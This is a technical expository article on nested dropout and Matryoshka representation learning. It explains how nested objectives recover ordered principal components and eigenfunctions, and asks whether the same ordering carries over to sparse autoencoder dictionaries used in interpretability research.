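# Nested dropout and Matryoshka representation learning as precedents for nested sparse dictionaries

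## Ordered codes, principal components and sparse dictionaries

An ordered code is a list of numbers that describes an input, with the most informative numbers first, so that a user can cut the list short and still have a usable description. Nested dropout and Matryoshka representation learning both train neural networks to produce such codes. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes from its internal activity. They have since applied the training objective behind both methods to sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many separate features. How well this works depends on much older linear algebra and on a difference between dense and sparse codes.

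### Autoencoders and the freedom in their codes

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an input x, a vector of d numbers, to a code z, a vector of K numbers called latents. The decoder maps z to a reconstruction x̂ of the input. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction loss, usually the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over a data set. If K is smaller than d, the autoencoder cannot simply copy the input, so the code summarizes it.

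In a linear autoencoder, an encoder matrix E computes the code z = Ex and a decoder matrix D computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz. The loss depends on E and D only through their product DE. For any invertible K × K matrix G, replacing E with GE and D with DG⁻¹ changes each code from z to Gz but leaves every reconstruction the same, because DG⁻¹GE = DE.

For example, suppose the inputs have three uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances 9, 4 and 1, and the autoencoder has two latents. An optimal solution copies the first two coordinates into the code and drops the third, for an average loss of 1. The input (3, −1, 1) gets the code (3, −1) and the reconstruction (3, −1, 0). Multiplying the code by the matrix G with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) changes it to (2, 4). Multiplying the decoder on the right by G⁻¹ changes its columns to (½, ½, 0) and (½, −½, 0), so the reconstruction is still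 2·(½, ½, 0) + 4·(½, −½, 0) = (3, −1, 0).

The two solutions have the same ordinary reconstruction loss, which always uses the full code. Their losses differ only when the code is truncated. With only the first latent, the original autoencoder has an average loss of 5, and the mixed one has 7.5.

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting set of optima as a smooth surface with one point for every invertible G and no preferred basis. The set includes rotations, scalings, reflections and reorderings of the latents. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) reports that, in practice, the solution training reaches is extremely sensitive to the initial weights, which makes experiments hard to repeat and compare. Linear autoencoders lack identifiability, which would require the optimum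 to fix the individual latents up to trivial changes such as sign.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis picks one basis from that set. For data with mean zero, the covariance matrix C is the d × d table whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. Its eigenvectors are the directions v for which Cv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. The principal components are these eigenvectors sorted by eigenvalue, largest first. Each component explains a share of the variance equal to its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the three-coordinate example, the components are the coordinate axes. The first explains 9/14 of the variance (64%), and the first two together explain 13/14 (93%).

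The Eckart-Young theorem (1936) shows that among all linear maps of rank m (maps whose output fills at most m dimensions), projection onto the top m components has the smallest squared reconstruction error. The remaining error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out, which here is 4 + 1 = 5 with one component and 1 with two. So after truncation, the untouched autoencoder in the example was already as good as any one-latent code could be. Going from m components to m + 1 adds a direction and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the best line lies inside the best plane.

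A linear autoencoder with K latents therefore finds the right subspace but does not determine the axes within it. Kunin and colleagues show that, when the data's covariance eigenvalues all differ, the loss as a function of the subspace alone has critical points only at the subspaces spanned by K of the principal components. Only one of these is a minimum. With three coordinates and two latents, there are three such planes, with losses of 1, 4 and 9, and gradient descent can escape the two with higher loss.

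Kunin and colleagues also show that weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of E and D, reduces this freedom without removing it. With weight decay, only rotations and reflections of the code leave the loss unchanged, and the principal directions can be recovered from the trained decoder by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. The result came from trying to explain a 2018 paper by Plaut, which reported recovering the principal directions this way from a linear autoencoder, although the symmetry should have made that impossible. Kunin and colleagues found weight decay in Plaut's implementation. The latents are still rotated by an arbitrary amount, and an analyst has to undo the rotation afterwards.

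Nested dropout addresses the problem during training by dropping every unit of the code after a randomly chosen position. Rippel and colleagues prove that, for a linear decoder with orthonormal columns, this recovers the individual principal components in order.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of this concerns codes shorter than the input. With K equal to d or larger, a linear autoencoder can copy its input perfectly without learning anything about the data. A sparse autoencoder has far more latents than input dimensions. Its constraint is that only a few latents may be nonzero for any given input.

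The reason to want a sparse dictionary is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to attempts to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated features. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so extra features have to overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from the others that are active. The overlap is tolerable when few features are active at once. The survey reports that, in theoretical models, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, whereas a method that exploits sparsity can work with a roughly linear width.

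The inputs to a sparse autoencoder are activations, the vectors that a network computes at some layer while it processes text or images. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the version that most later work builds on:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

Here b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix D is the dictionary and its columns are atoms, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of k atoms plus the offset. TopK sets the number of active latents directly. Earlier designs instead passed the latents through a ReLU, which zeroes negative values, and included a penalty in the loss on the sum of the latents. That penalty shrinks every active latent toward zero and has a coefficient to tune.

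Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. Large dictionaries tend to have many dead latents, meaning latents that never activate. The share of dead latents reached 90% in some of their tests without countermeasures, but was 7% in their largest autoencoder, which used countermeasures.

Sparse dictionaries appeal to interpretability researchers because many atoms seem to correspond to something a person can name. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) lists topics, syntactic patterns and visual components among the common interpretations of atoms, and notes that researchers also steer models by switching chosen atoms on or off.

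But good reconstruction is weak evidence for any such reading. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly if its atoms densely filled the space, but it would reveal no structure. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Such a reading should at least require that two training runs on the same data find the same atoms.

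### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity rules out most of the mixing that a linear autoencoder allows. For example, if only one of two latents may be active, (3, 0) and (0, 2) are valid codes. The matrix G from the earlier example turns them into (3, 3) and (2, −2), which are invalid because both latents are active. Swapping the latents is still allowed, as is doubling one latent while halving its atom.

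Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove the general version. A code is k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero entries. If k is smaller than the number of latents, the only invertible matrices that keep every k-sparse code k-sparse are those that just reorder and rescale its entries. Implementations often fix the atoms at unit length, and non-negative latents rule out sign changes. With both constraints, only the order can change, so K atoms have K! equivalent arrangements.

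That result compares a dictionary with remixed copies of itself. A quite different dictionary might fit the same data equally well, and ruling that out requires further conditions. Under those conditions, the factorisation of the data into dictionary and codes is unique up to order and scale, which *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls "essentially unique".

One condition is that the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, exceeds 2k. No input then has two different k-sparse codes, because the difference between them would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would decode to zero, which would make those atoms dependent. For example, three atoms in a plane, no two of them parallel, have spark 3. Codes with one active latent are unique, but codes with two are ambiguous because any pair of atoms can produce any point in the plane.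 Since any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, k can be at most half of d. Within that limit, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix satisfies the condition. However, confirming it for a particular matrix is NP-hard, so nobody can routinely check a large trained dictionary.

The data also have to be varied enough, as Hillar and Sommer's proof for one active latent shows. In the proof, each of the K atoms appears alone in one sample. Any other dictionary that fits the data must reproduce each sample by scaling one of its own atoms. It cannot use the same atom for two samples, because the two original atoms would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. The other dictionary is therefore the original with its atoms reordered and rescaled.

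When more latents are active, the argument requires samples from many combinations of atoms, and the number of samples that suffices grows quickly. For 100 atoms with 5 active, Hillar and Sommer's general construction uses about 3 × 10¹⁶ samples, while Garfinkle and Hillar's bound, which also allows for noise, is about 3 × 10¹⁰. For a dictionary of 16 million atoms, Garfinkle and Hillar's bound exceeds 10²¹ with only two active. These counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer samples suffice when the combinations are well chosen. Still, the counts don't provide a guarantee about a dictionary trained on 40 billion tokens.

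Variety can fail in a more ordinary way, when two features always occur together. No reconstruction objective can then reliably separate them without extra assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes. Training can replace the two atoms with other combinations that span the same plane and use the same number of active latents. This is the free mixing of the linear case, limited to that pair.

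Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful about the theory. They argue that training moves a TopK autoencoder toward the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. On their account, TopK makes the codes exactly sparse, the loss pushes reconstruction error toward zero, and the spark condition holds if encoding a decoded code returns the same code. The argument is weakest on zero error. When Gao and colleagues substituted their largest autoencoder's reconstructions into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to the level expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

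Nelson and colleagues add that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same reconstruction accuracy while activating different atoms on some inputs.

Reported agreement between runs varies accordingly. Song and colleagues cite an overlap as low as 30% for standard sparse autoencoders and obtain 0.80 for TopK ones. These figures are hard to compare because the first is the share of atoms in common and the second is the average similarity of matched atoms.

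### From nested dropout to ordered dictionaries

Rippel and colleagues introduced nested dropout for autoencoders in 2014, with image retrieval and compression in mind. Matryoshka representation learning followed in 2022 and trained embeddings (the dense codes used to compare items in search) to work at a few chosen lengths. The first Matryoshka sparse autoencoders appeared in late 2024. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes them as an adaptation of the embedding method, with nested dictionaries of increasing size inside one autoencoder. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, December 2025) returned to nested dropout to give every atom a place in the order.

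A linear code needs its latents unmixed and sorted, while a dictionary that meets the uniqueness conditions only needs its atoms sorted. In the linear case, however, the Eckart-Young theorem shows that the first m principal directions are the best choice for every code length m. The spark condition does not imply that the best dictionary of m atoms is contained in the best dictionary of m + 1. Without a guarantee of this nesting, it is an open question how much of the earlier methods' behaviour carries over to sparse dictionaries, especially the recovery of components in order.

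## How nested dropout orders a linear code and recovers principal components

Ordinary dropout deletes units of a neural network at random during training, independently for each unit. Nested dropout, as Rippel and colleagues define it, deletes units only from the code. It draws a single random cut-off m between 1 and K, and the decoder has to reconstruct the input from the first m latents (the prefix).

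Nested dropout always keeps latents 1 to 6 when it keeps latent 7, whereas ordinary dropout may keep latent 7 and drop latent 3. Training can therefore fit latent 7 as a correction to the six before it. Latent 1 has to be useful by itself because some draws drop all the other latents.

### The objective and its weights

Write x̂(m) for the reconstruction from the first m latents. The prefix loss L(m) is the average of ‖x − x̂(m)‖² over the data, which is the ordinary loss of an autoencoder with m latents. If the cut-off equals m with probability p(m), the expected training loss is

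L = p(1)L(1) + p(2)L(2) + … + p(K)L(K)

This is a nested objective whose weights are the cut-off probabilities. Rippel and colleagues estimate it by sampling a separate cut-off for each example in a training batch, and the optimiser takes a step on the resulting losses. For a linear autoencoder, *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proposes computing the sum directly instead, as Oftadeh and colleagues did in the same year.

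Rippel and colleagues draw the cut-off from a geometric distribution, p(m) = (1 − ρ)ρᵐ⁻¹. With ρ = 0.9, about 10% of draws keep only the first latent and 9% keep the first two. Their proofs hold for any distribution that gives every cut-off from 1 to K positive probability. If all the probability is on K, the objective is that of an ordinary autoencoder, which can mix the latents freely.

Suppose a broadcaster compresses a video once, and viewers with slow connections receive only the first part of each code. If p(m) is the share of viewers who receive the first m bits, then L is the average distortion across the audience.

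It is not yet obvious why this average should put the latents in order, since each p(m) multiplies a whole prefix. Rewriting the sum latent by latent makes the reason visible. Let L(0) be the loss with no latents at all, which for data with mean zero is the total variance. Let Δ(j) = L(j − 1) − L(j) be the error that latent j removes when it joins the latents before it. Then L(m) is L(0) minus the first m of these gains. The gain Δ(j) counts in every prefix of length j or more, so averaging over the cut-off gives

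L = L(0) − w(1)Δ(1) − w(2)Δ(2) − … − w(K)Δ(K), with w(j) = p(j) + p(j + 1) + … + p(K)

The weight w(j) is the probability that latent j remains after the cut. It equals 1 for the first latent and drops by p(j) from latent j to latent j + 1. The weights therefore decrease along the code for any distribution in which every p(j) is positive. For the geometric distribution with ρ = 0.9, they are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If two latents can split a fixed total gain in different ways, the loss is lowest when the earlier one takes as much as possible.

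Rippel and colleagues write this telescoping sum in terms of information. Under a standard approximation, lowering an autoencoder's loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code, meaning how much the code reveals about the input. Each Δ(j) is then the extra information that latent j supplies. They also note what happens when a cut-off has probability zero. If p(j) = 0, latents j and j + 1 have the same weight, and the objective no longer ranks one above the other. (Their text names latents j − 1 and j, apparently an index slip.)

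### A worked example

In this example, the data's covariance has eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1, so the total variance is 9. The autoencoder has two latents, both cut-offs have probability ½, and the decoder's columns are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of unit length. The best encoder for such a decoder is its transpose, and the loss for a prefix is 9 minus the variance along the columns it uses.

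The table compares three decoders whose columns span the plane of the first two principal components.

| Decoder columns | Variance captured by latents 1 and 2 | One-latent loss | Full loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components in order | 5 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 4 and 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Principal components swapped | 3 and 5 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

The full loss is 1 in all three cases, so they differ only in the one-latent loss. The telescoping sum, with weights 1 and ½, gives the same nested losses. For example, the nested loss in principal-component order is 9 − 5 − ½·3 = 2.5.

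Other angles are just as easy to work out. If the first column makes an angle θ with the first principal component, still within the plane, latent 1 captures 5cos²θ + 3sin²θ and the nested loss is 2.5 + sin²θ. More generally, the excess over the best value is

p(1) · (λ₁ − λ₂) · sin²θ

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues. The excess vanishes at every angle if p(1) is zero, and it also vanishes if the eigenvalues are equal. With eigenvalues 4, 4 and 1, the nested loss is 3 at every angle, so nested dropout finds the plane and leaves the axes undetermined. Near-ties have a milder version of the problem. With eigenvalues 4.01, 3.99 and 1, the ordered solution is still the only optimum apart from signs, but even a complete swap raises the loss by just 0.01.

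### Why every optimum is ordered

The example compared only solutions within one plane, but Rippel and colleagues' first theorem covers all linear autoencoders. They prove that every optimum of the nested dropout problem is also an optimum of the ordinary autoencoder problem.

Let L*(m) be the lowest value that L(m) can take for any linear autoencoder. The nested loss can never fall below the floor

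p(1)L*(1) + p(2)L*(2) + … + p(K)L*(K)

By the Eckart-Young theorem, the top m principal components attain the minimum reconstruction error L*(m), and increasing m adds components without changing the earlier ones. A single autoencoder whose latents are the principal components in order therefore attains the minimum for every m, so its nested dropout loss equals the lower bound. In the example, that bound is ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5.

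Every optimum of the mixture must minimise every prefix loss. If one prefix loss were above its minimum, its positive weight p(m) would raise the total above the weighted sum of the minima, and no other term could compensate because none can go below its own minimum. One of those losses is L(K), the ordinary reconstruction loss, which proves the theorem.

So in the linear case, a code that works at every length can reconstruct the data as well at full length as a code optimized for that length alone. This follows from the Eckart-Young theorem. It is unusual because minimizing an average of several losses usually involves a compromise between them.

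### From nested subspaces to single components

If every prefix is optimal, the latents are nearly determined. When the eigenvalues are distinct and the data vary in every direction, each m has a unique best linear reconstruction, the projection of x onto the top m principal components. At an optimum of nested dropout, x̂(m) must therefore be that projection for every m.

The decoder is linear, so x̂(m) is a sum with one term per latent. Subtracting x̂(m − 1) from it removes every term except the last. If vₘ is the m-th principal component, written as a unit vector, then

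(latent m) × (decoder column m) = x̂(m) − x̂(m − 1) = (vₘ · x) vₘ

Column m must therefore be a multiple of vₘ, say c·vₘ, and latent m must be (vₘ · x)/c. Each latent has only one free number, the nonzero c, which sets its scale and sign. With 100 latents, nested dropout leaves 100 free numbers, while an ordinary linear autoencoder leaves an invertible 100 × 100 matrix free, which is 10,000 numbers.

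*Operator SVD with Neural Networks via Nested Low-Rank Approximation* (Ryu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this subtraction step to a more general problem. Rippel and colleagues use a matrix argument instead, and their second theorem is weaker. They write the optimal code as a matrix T times the principal-component coordinates of the input, and the decoder compensates with T⁻¹. Under the theorem, every top-left square block of T must be invertible, and its inverse must equal the matching block of T⁻¹. This rules out reordering the components. For instance, swapping the first two puts a zero in the top-left corner of T, so the 1 × 1 block has no inverse.

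The condition still admits matrices that are not optimal. One example is the matrix T with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If y₁ and y₂ are the input's coordinates along the first two components, the code is (y₁ + y₂, y₂). Both latents together reconstruct the input as well as before. With the first latent alone, the reconstruction is (y₁ + y₂)v₁, which omits y₂ along v₂ and wrongly adds it along v₁. In the example with eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1, the one-latent loss rises from 4 to 7 and the nested loss from 2.5 to 4.

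The equations in the proof of the second theorem are enough to exclude such cases. Matching the encoder's prefixes forces every entry of T above the diagonal to be zero, and matching the decoder's prefixes does the same for every entry below it. T is therefore diagonal, which is also what the subtraction gives.

The third theorem adds the constraint that the decoder's columns are orthonormal. The ordered principal components are then the unique optimum up to sign, provided the eigenvalues are distinct. The constraint fixes each column's length, so c can only be 1 or −1, which leaves 2ᴷ optima. The theorem omits both qualifications, but they matter little in practice because a sign flip is easy to undo and exactly equal eigenvalues are rare in measured data.

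The nested loss selects the directions and their order. The orthonormality constraint then only sets their lengths, which is a smaller role than the theorem's wording might suggest. Orthonormality alone would still permit the 45-degree rotation in the table.

Rippel and colleagues state that their proofs extend to encoders with a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) on the output, but they omit the details. They offer no such theorem for deep autoencoders. The theorems describe only optima and do not establish whether training reaches one.

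Scholz and Vigário proposed a forerunner of nested dropout, hierarchical principal component analysis, in 2002. According to *σ-PCA* (2023), their method was similar but used no random sampling and could handle only a limited number of dimensions.

### When no shared optimum exists

The floor argument uses one fact about principal components, which is that the same solution minimises every prefix loss. Many optimisation problems have no such solution.

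Suppose three towns lie along a road at kilometres 0, 5 and 10, and we want to place depots to minimise the sum of squared distances from each town to its nearest depot. The best place for a single depot is kilometre 5, which gives a sum of 50. The best places for two depots are 0 and 7.5, or 2.5 and 10, which give a sum of 12.5. Neither pair includes a depot at 5, so adding a second depot to the best single one can't produce a best pair.

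A planner could still minimise a nested objective, with weight w on the one-depot cost and 1 − w on the two-depot cost. The best first depot is then at kilometre 15/(2 + w), or its mirror image, with the second at the far end of the road. With equal weights, the first depot goes at kilometre 6 and the costs are 53 and 17, each higher than the planner could achieve by optimising for that number of depots alone. The best position for the first depot also changes with the weights, whereas the ordered principal components are optimal for any positive weights.

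Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, define the property that the depots lack. They consider a sequence of problems, where the m-th problem looks for the best m functions. The sequence has orthogonal nested minimisers if it meets two conditions:

- Every best solution with m − 1 functions becomes a best solution with m functions on adding some nonzero function.
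- Every function that completes a solution in this way is orthogonal to all the functions already there.

A linear autoencoder with distinct eigenvalues satisfies both conditions. Even if the first m − 1 latents are an arbitrary mixture of the top m − 1 components, their joint reconstruction is still the projection onto the span of those components. Subtracting this projection leaves vₘ as the only direction to add, and vₘ is perpendicular to all the earlier components.

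The extension condition guarantees that a shared optimum exists, so the floor argument holds and the spans are ordered. This condition alone does not determine the individual functions, because adding some of the first function to the second leaves the plane they span unchanged. The orthogonality condition rules out this mixing.

To enforce orthogonality, nested dropout must share one decoder across prefix lengths as well as sum the losses. If each length had its own linear decoder, fitted to that length alone, the loss at length m would depend only on the span of the first m latents. The code (y₁, y₂ + 3y₁) would then do exactly as well as (y₁, y₂) at both lengths, because the two-latent decoder could subtract the extra 3y₁. With a shared decoder, the one-latent prefix already ties the first column to v₁ at a fixed scale, so the decoder cannot cancel the 3y₁ that the second latent adds to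 the reconstruction.

### Eigenfunctions and contrastive learning

Varıcı and colleagues need the definition because their problem concerns functions, to which principal component analysis does not directly apply. In much of representation learning, an encoder learns from pairs, such as an image and its caption or two altered copies of the same photograph. They describe the pairing by a kernel, k(x, a), which is the probability of seeing x and a together divided by what it would be if the two were independent. The kernel is like a matrix with a row for every possible x and a column for every possible a. Its eigenfunctions (strictly, singular functions when x and a are of different kinds) serve as the principal components, and its eigenvalues rank them.

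Their theorems concern any training problem that has orthogonal nested minimisers and whose best solutions for each m span the top m eigenfunctions. They assume distinct singular values throughout.

The theorem on sequential nesting covers training that finds the first function, freezes it, finds the best second function given the first, and so on. Each step recovers the next eigenfunction up to scale. The theorem on joint nesting covers training all the functions together on a weighted sum of the losses for 1, 2, …, d functions. For any positive weights, the minimisers are again the eigenfunctions in order, up to scale. The proof is essentially Rippel and colleagues' floor argument, but it uses orthogonality where theirs used matrices.

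The best approximation of the kernel by a sum of d products of functions satisfies both requirements. Schmidt proved the relevant theorem in 1907. It is the counterpart of Eckart-Young for operators, which map functions to functions as matrices map vectors to vectors.

The result applies to contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give matching items similar codes and unrelated items dissimilar ones. Varıcı and colleagues show that one common version, the spectral contrastive loss, is a special case of this kernel approximation. The loss depends on the codes only through their inner products, which don't change when every code is rotated in the same way. Contrastive training by itself therefore recovers the span of the top eigenfunctions but not the individual eigenfunctions. A linear autoencoder with weight decay has the same rotational freedom. Nesting removes this freedom because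 truncating a code after rotating it gives a different result from truncating it before.

The Rayleigh-Ritz method, a classical procedure in numerical linear algebra, is an alternative to retraining with a nested loss. It takes the span that ordinary training found, measures how the kernel acts within it, and computes the eigenfunctions from the resulting small matrix. It works on a finished model, even one whose weights are private. Varıcı and colleagues suggest that it could reduce the need for Matryoshka training.

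They compared the two remedies, joint nesting and Rayleigh-Ritz, on synthetic kernels with known eigenfunctions. They measured the mean squared error between the true and estimated functions, which would be 2 for two unrelated functions of unit size. On kernels built from Legendre polynomials, the spectral contrastive loss with joint nesting had an error of 0.068 when estimating three functions and 0.109 when estimating five. With Rayleigh-Ritz, the errors were 0.111 and 0.229. But with an objective based on the Rayleigh quotient, a different classical characterisation of eigenfunctions, Rayleigh-Ritz was more accurate than joint nesting on the same kernels. VICReg, a popular method that trains without mismatched pairs, did much worse, with a joint-nesting error of 1.0 for five functions. Varıcı and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how it estimates covariances from small batches.

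When training on images with the spectral contrastive loss, Varıcı and colleagues rescaled every code to unit length, as is usual. This stabilised training and improved performance by about 10% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. But after the rescaling, the minimisers no longer correspond to the true eigenspace, so the theorems don't directly apply. Joint nesting still did consistently better on ImageNette than separate encoders trained for each code length, while Rayleigh-Ritz did worse than the separate encoders. Joint nesting may have done well because it rescales each prefix separately. The result supports nested training as a practical method, but it isn't evidence that the latents were eigenfunctions.

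### Nested low-rank approximation

Ryu and colleagues had reached the joint-nesting result a year earlier for approximating an operator. Their method represents the approximation as a sum of products of two functions, one from the operator's input space and one from its output space. If the top L + 1 singular values are distinct, minimising the nested loss over L products gives the singular functions in order, whatever positive weights the loss terms have. Varıcı and colleagues present this result as a special case of their theorem, and Ryu and colleagues credit the idea of joint nesting to Xu and Zheng.

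The method corresponds closely to the linear autoencoder. Only the product of each pair of functions is fixed, so one can double while the other halves, as an encoder row and a decoder column can. The product of their sizes gives the singular value, so the method learns each latent's importance as well as its direction. When Ryu and colleagues collect the terms of the nested loss, the weight on function j is the sum of the prefix weights from j onward, the same quantity as w(j) in nested dropout.

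In one test, Ryu and colleagues used the first 16 states of a hydrogen atom confined to a plane, a physics problem with a known solution. One state has the largest eigenvalue, and groups of three, five and seven states share the next three. As with the tied eigenvalues in the example above (4, 4 and 1), no nested loss can separate the states within a group, so they rotated the learned functions within each group before comparing them with the true ones. The rotated functions matched the true ones reliably, with errors about ten times smaller than those of two earlier neural methods.

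The same experiment tests the claim that nesting does not increase the error at full length. The error for the span of all 16 functions was 3.56 × 10⁻⁴ without nesting, 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ with joint nesting and 2.06 × 10⁻⁴ with sequential nesting. The theory predicts equal errors at the optimum, so the small advantage of nesting is presumably due to how training went.

Ryu and colleagues also trained a single network to match sketches with photographs, using codes of 512 numbers. Joint nesting reached a precision of 0.67 among the top 100 results on one test split, and the first 128 numbers alone performed nearly as well as the full code. The last 128 were nearly useless by themselves. When they truncated the codes of a network trained without nesting, its performance fell between those of the first and last 128 numbers, as one would expect if its information were spread across all 512 positions.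 Sequential nesting reached a precision of only about 0.2, although it had done slightly better than joint nesting on the atom, where each function had its own network. When functions share parameters, an update meant for a later function can disturb an earlier one that was already correct.

Ryu and colleagues point out that their method, unlike Matryoshka representation learning, has the same optimum for all positive weights. Matryoshka representation learning, as first published, sums a classification loss over prefixes, and they say that different weights would then characterise different features. The depots behaved this way, and we should expect the same of any loss without a shared optimum. Varıcı and colleagues claim more broadly that Matryoshka training extracts eigenfunctions in order, but their theorem supports this only for losses that meet its requirements, and they do not show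 that the classification loss does.

Even where the guarantee holds, the directions need not be ordered by variance. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) reports a proof that training on every prefix length recovers the ordered principal directions in the linear setting. It also extends the analysis to the Fisher discriminant, a classical criterion for separating labelled classes, and argues that the preferred directions depend on the objective. Under the Fisher criterion, a direction with little variance can come early in the code if it separates the classes well.

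## Choosing the prefixes and reaching the ordered solution in training

For a linear autoencoder, the ordered principal components are optimal under any positive weights on the prefixes. Training still requires choosing which prefix lengths to include, how to divide the weight among them, and whether to sample cut-offs or sum over all of them. The choice of prefix lengths determines how much of the order the objective can determine, while the weights and the use of sampling or summing mostly affect how long training takes to find that order.

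### Prefix lengths with no weight

Since w(j) is the probability that latent j remains after the cut, the difference w(i) − w(j) for two latents i < j is the probability of a cut-off that keeps i and drops j. Suppose the decoder's columns are the principal components in order, and we rotate columns i and j into each other by an angle θ. The nested loss rises by

(w(i) − w(j)) · (λᵢ − λⱼ) · sin²θ

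If no cut-off falls between the two latents, the first factor is zero and the rotation does not change the loss. Latents j and j + 1 are therefore exchangeable when p(j) = 0.

Full-prefix training gives every length some weight, while block training uses only a few lengths. In a code of eight latents trained at lengths 2, 4 and 8, the difference x̂(4) − x̂(2) must equal the projection of the input onto components 3 and 4. This difference is the joint contribution of latents 3 and 4, so any invertible mixing of the two leaves it unchanged if the decoder is adjusted to match. The objective therefore orders the blocks of two, two and four latents, but not the latents within each block.

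This leaves 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 free numbers, compared with 8 for full-prefix training and 64 for an ordinary linear autoencoder. With orthonormal decoder columns, the remaining freedom is a rotation or reflection within each block. The two pairs have one free angle each, and the block of four has six.

Truncating the code at a trained length gives the best possible loss for that length. At other lengths, the loss depends on how training rotated the block. If the eigenvalues are 8, 7, 6, ..., 1, the best possible loss at length 4 is 10, and block training reaches it. At length 5, the best possible loss is 6. With orthonormal columns, the block-trained code can have any loss from 6 to 9, because its fifth latent may point in any direction among the last four components.

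### Dividing the weight

The weights w(j) start at 1 and can't fall below zero, so the differences in weight between neighbouring latents add up to at most 1. If a schedule uses large differences to separate the early latents, only small ones remain to separate the late latents. Keeping the late latents in most draws leaves only small differences across all the latents.

The table compares four schedules for a code of 100 latents. In the geometric schedules, any probability beyond length 100 goes to the full code. The last schedule puts half the probability on the full code and spreads the rest evenly over the shorter prefixes.

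| Schedule | Draws that keep latent 10 | Latent 50 | Latent 100 | Weight separating latents 1 and 2 | Weight separating latents 99 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, ρ = 0.9 | 39% | 0.6% | 0.003% | 0.1 | 0.000003 |
| Geometric, ρ = 0.97 | 76% | 22% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| Uniform | 91% | 51% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half on the full code | 95% | 75% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The uniform schedule separates every pair of neighbours equally, but it keeps latent 100 in only one draw in a hundred. The last schedule trains latent 100 fifty times as often but gives half the separation.

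### Starved latents and unit sweeping

Rippel and colleagues encountered the problem in the first row when they trained a 100-latent autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With ρ = 0.9, training keeps latent 100 in about 3 of every 100,000 draws, so one pass over the 50,000 training images would update it once or twice.

A larger ρ postpones the problem. For image retrieval, *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* used ρ = 0.97 and a deep autoencoder with a 512-latent code, trained for two passes over 79 million images, or about 159 million draws. Plain nested dropout would keep latent 512 in only about 28 of those draws.

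Their remedy, unit sweeping, goes through the latents in order from the first, freezing each one once it has converged and omitting its gradient from then on. It relies on early latents rarely appearing in the same draw as late ones. Under a geometric schedule, a draw that keeps latent i also keeps a later latent j with probability ρʲ⁻ⁱ. With ρ = 0.9, latent 51 is present in only 0.5% of the draws that train latent 1, so latent 1 can converge while latent 51 is still changing.

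The geometric distribution is memoryless, so sweeping doesn't change the relative weights of the remaining latents. Cut-offs past latent 50 are distributed as if the code started at latent 51. Once the first 50 latents are frozen, training can sample only these cut-offs, so that latent 51 receives a gradient every time.

Freezing is harmless in the linear case, where the best solutions are nested, but it would be a mistake in the depot example.

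Starvation also makes regularisation harder. The reconstruction gradient shrinks for later latents, but the gradient of an ordinary weight penalty does not, so a penalty that is mild for latent 1 can outweigh the reconstruction gradient for latent 100. Rippel and colleagues therefore gave each latent its own penalty coefficient and adjusted the coefficients during training to keep the ratio of the two gradients at a preset value.

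### Sampling a cut-off or summing the prefixes

Sampling takes little compute, because each example needs only one reconstruction, but it adds noise. When each example has its own prefix length, the noise persists even at the optimum, because the gradients cancel across the whole data set only if every example uses the same length. According to *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, by Bao, Lucas and colleagues, this variance prevents the original algorithm from converging to the exact principal subspace.

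The alternative is to compute the expected loss directly. Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of all K prefixes with equal weight. Bao and colleagues allow any distribution over cut-offs and call the result deterministic nested dropout.

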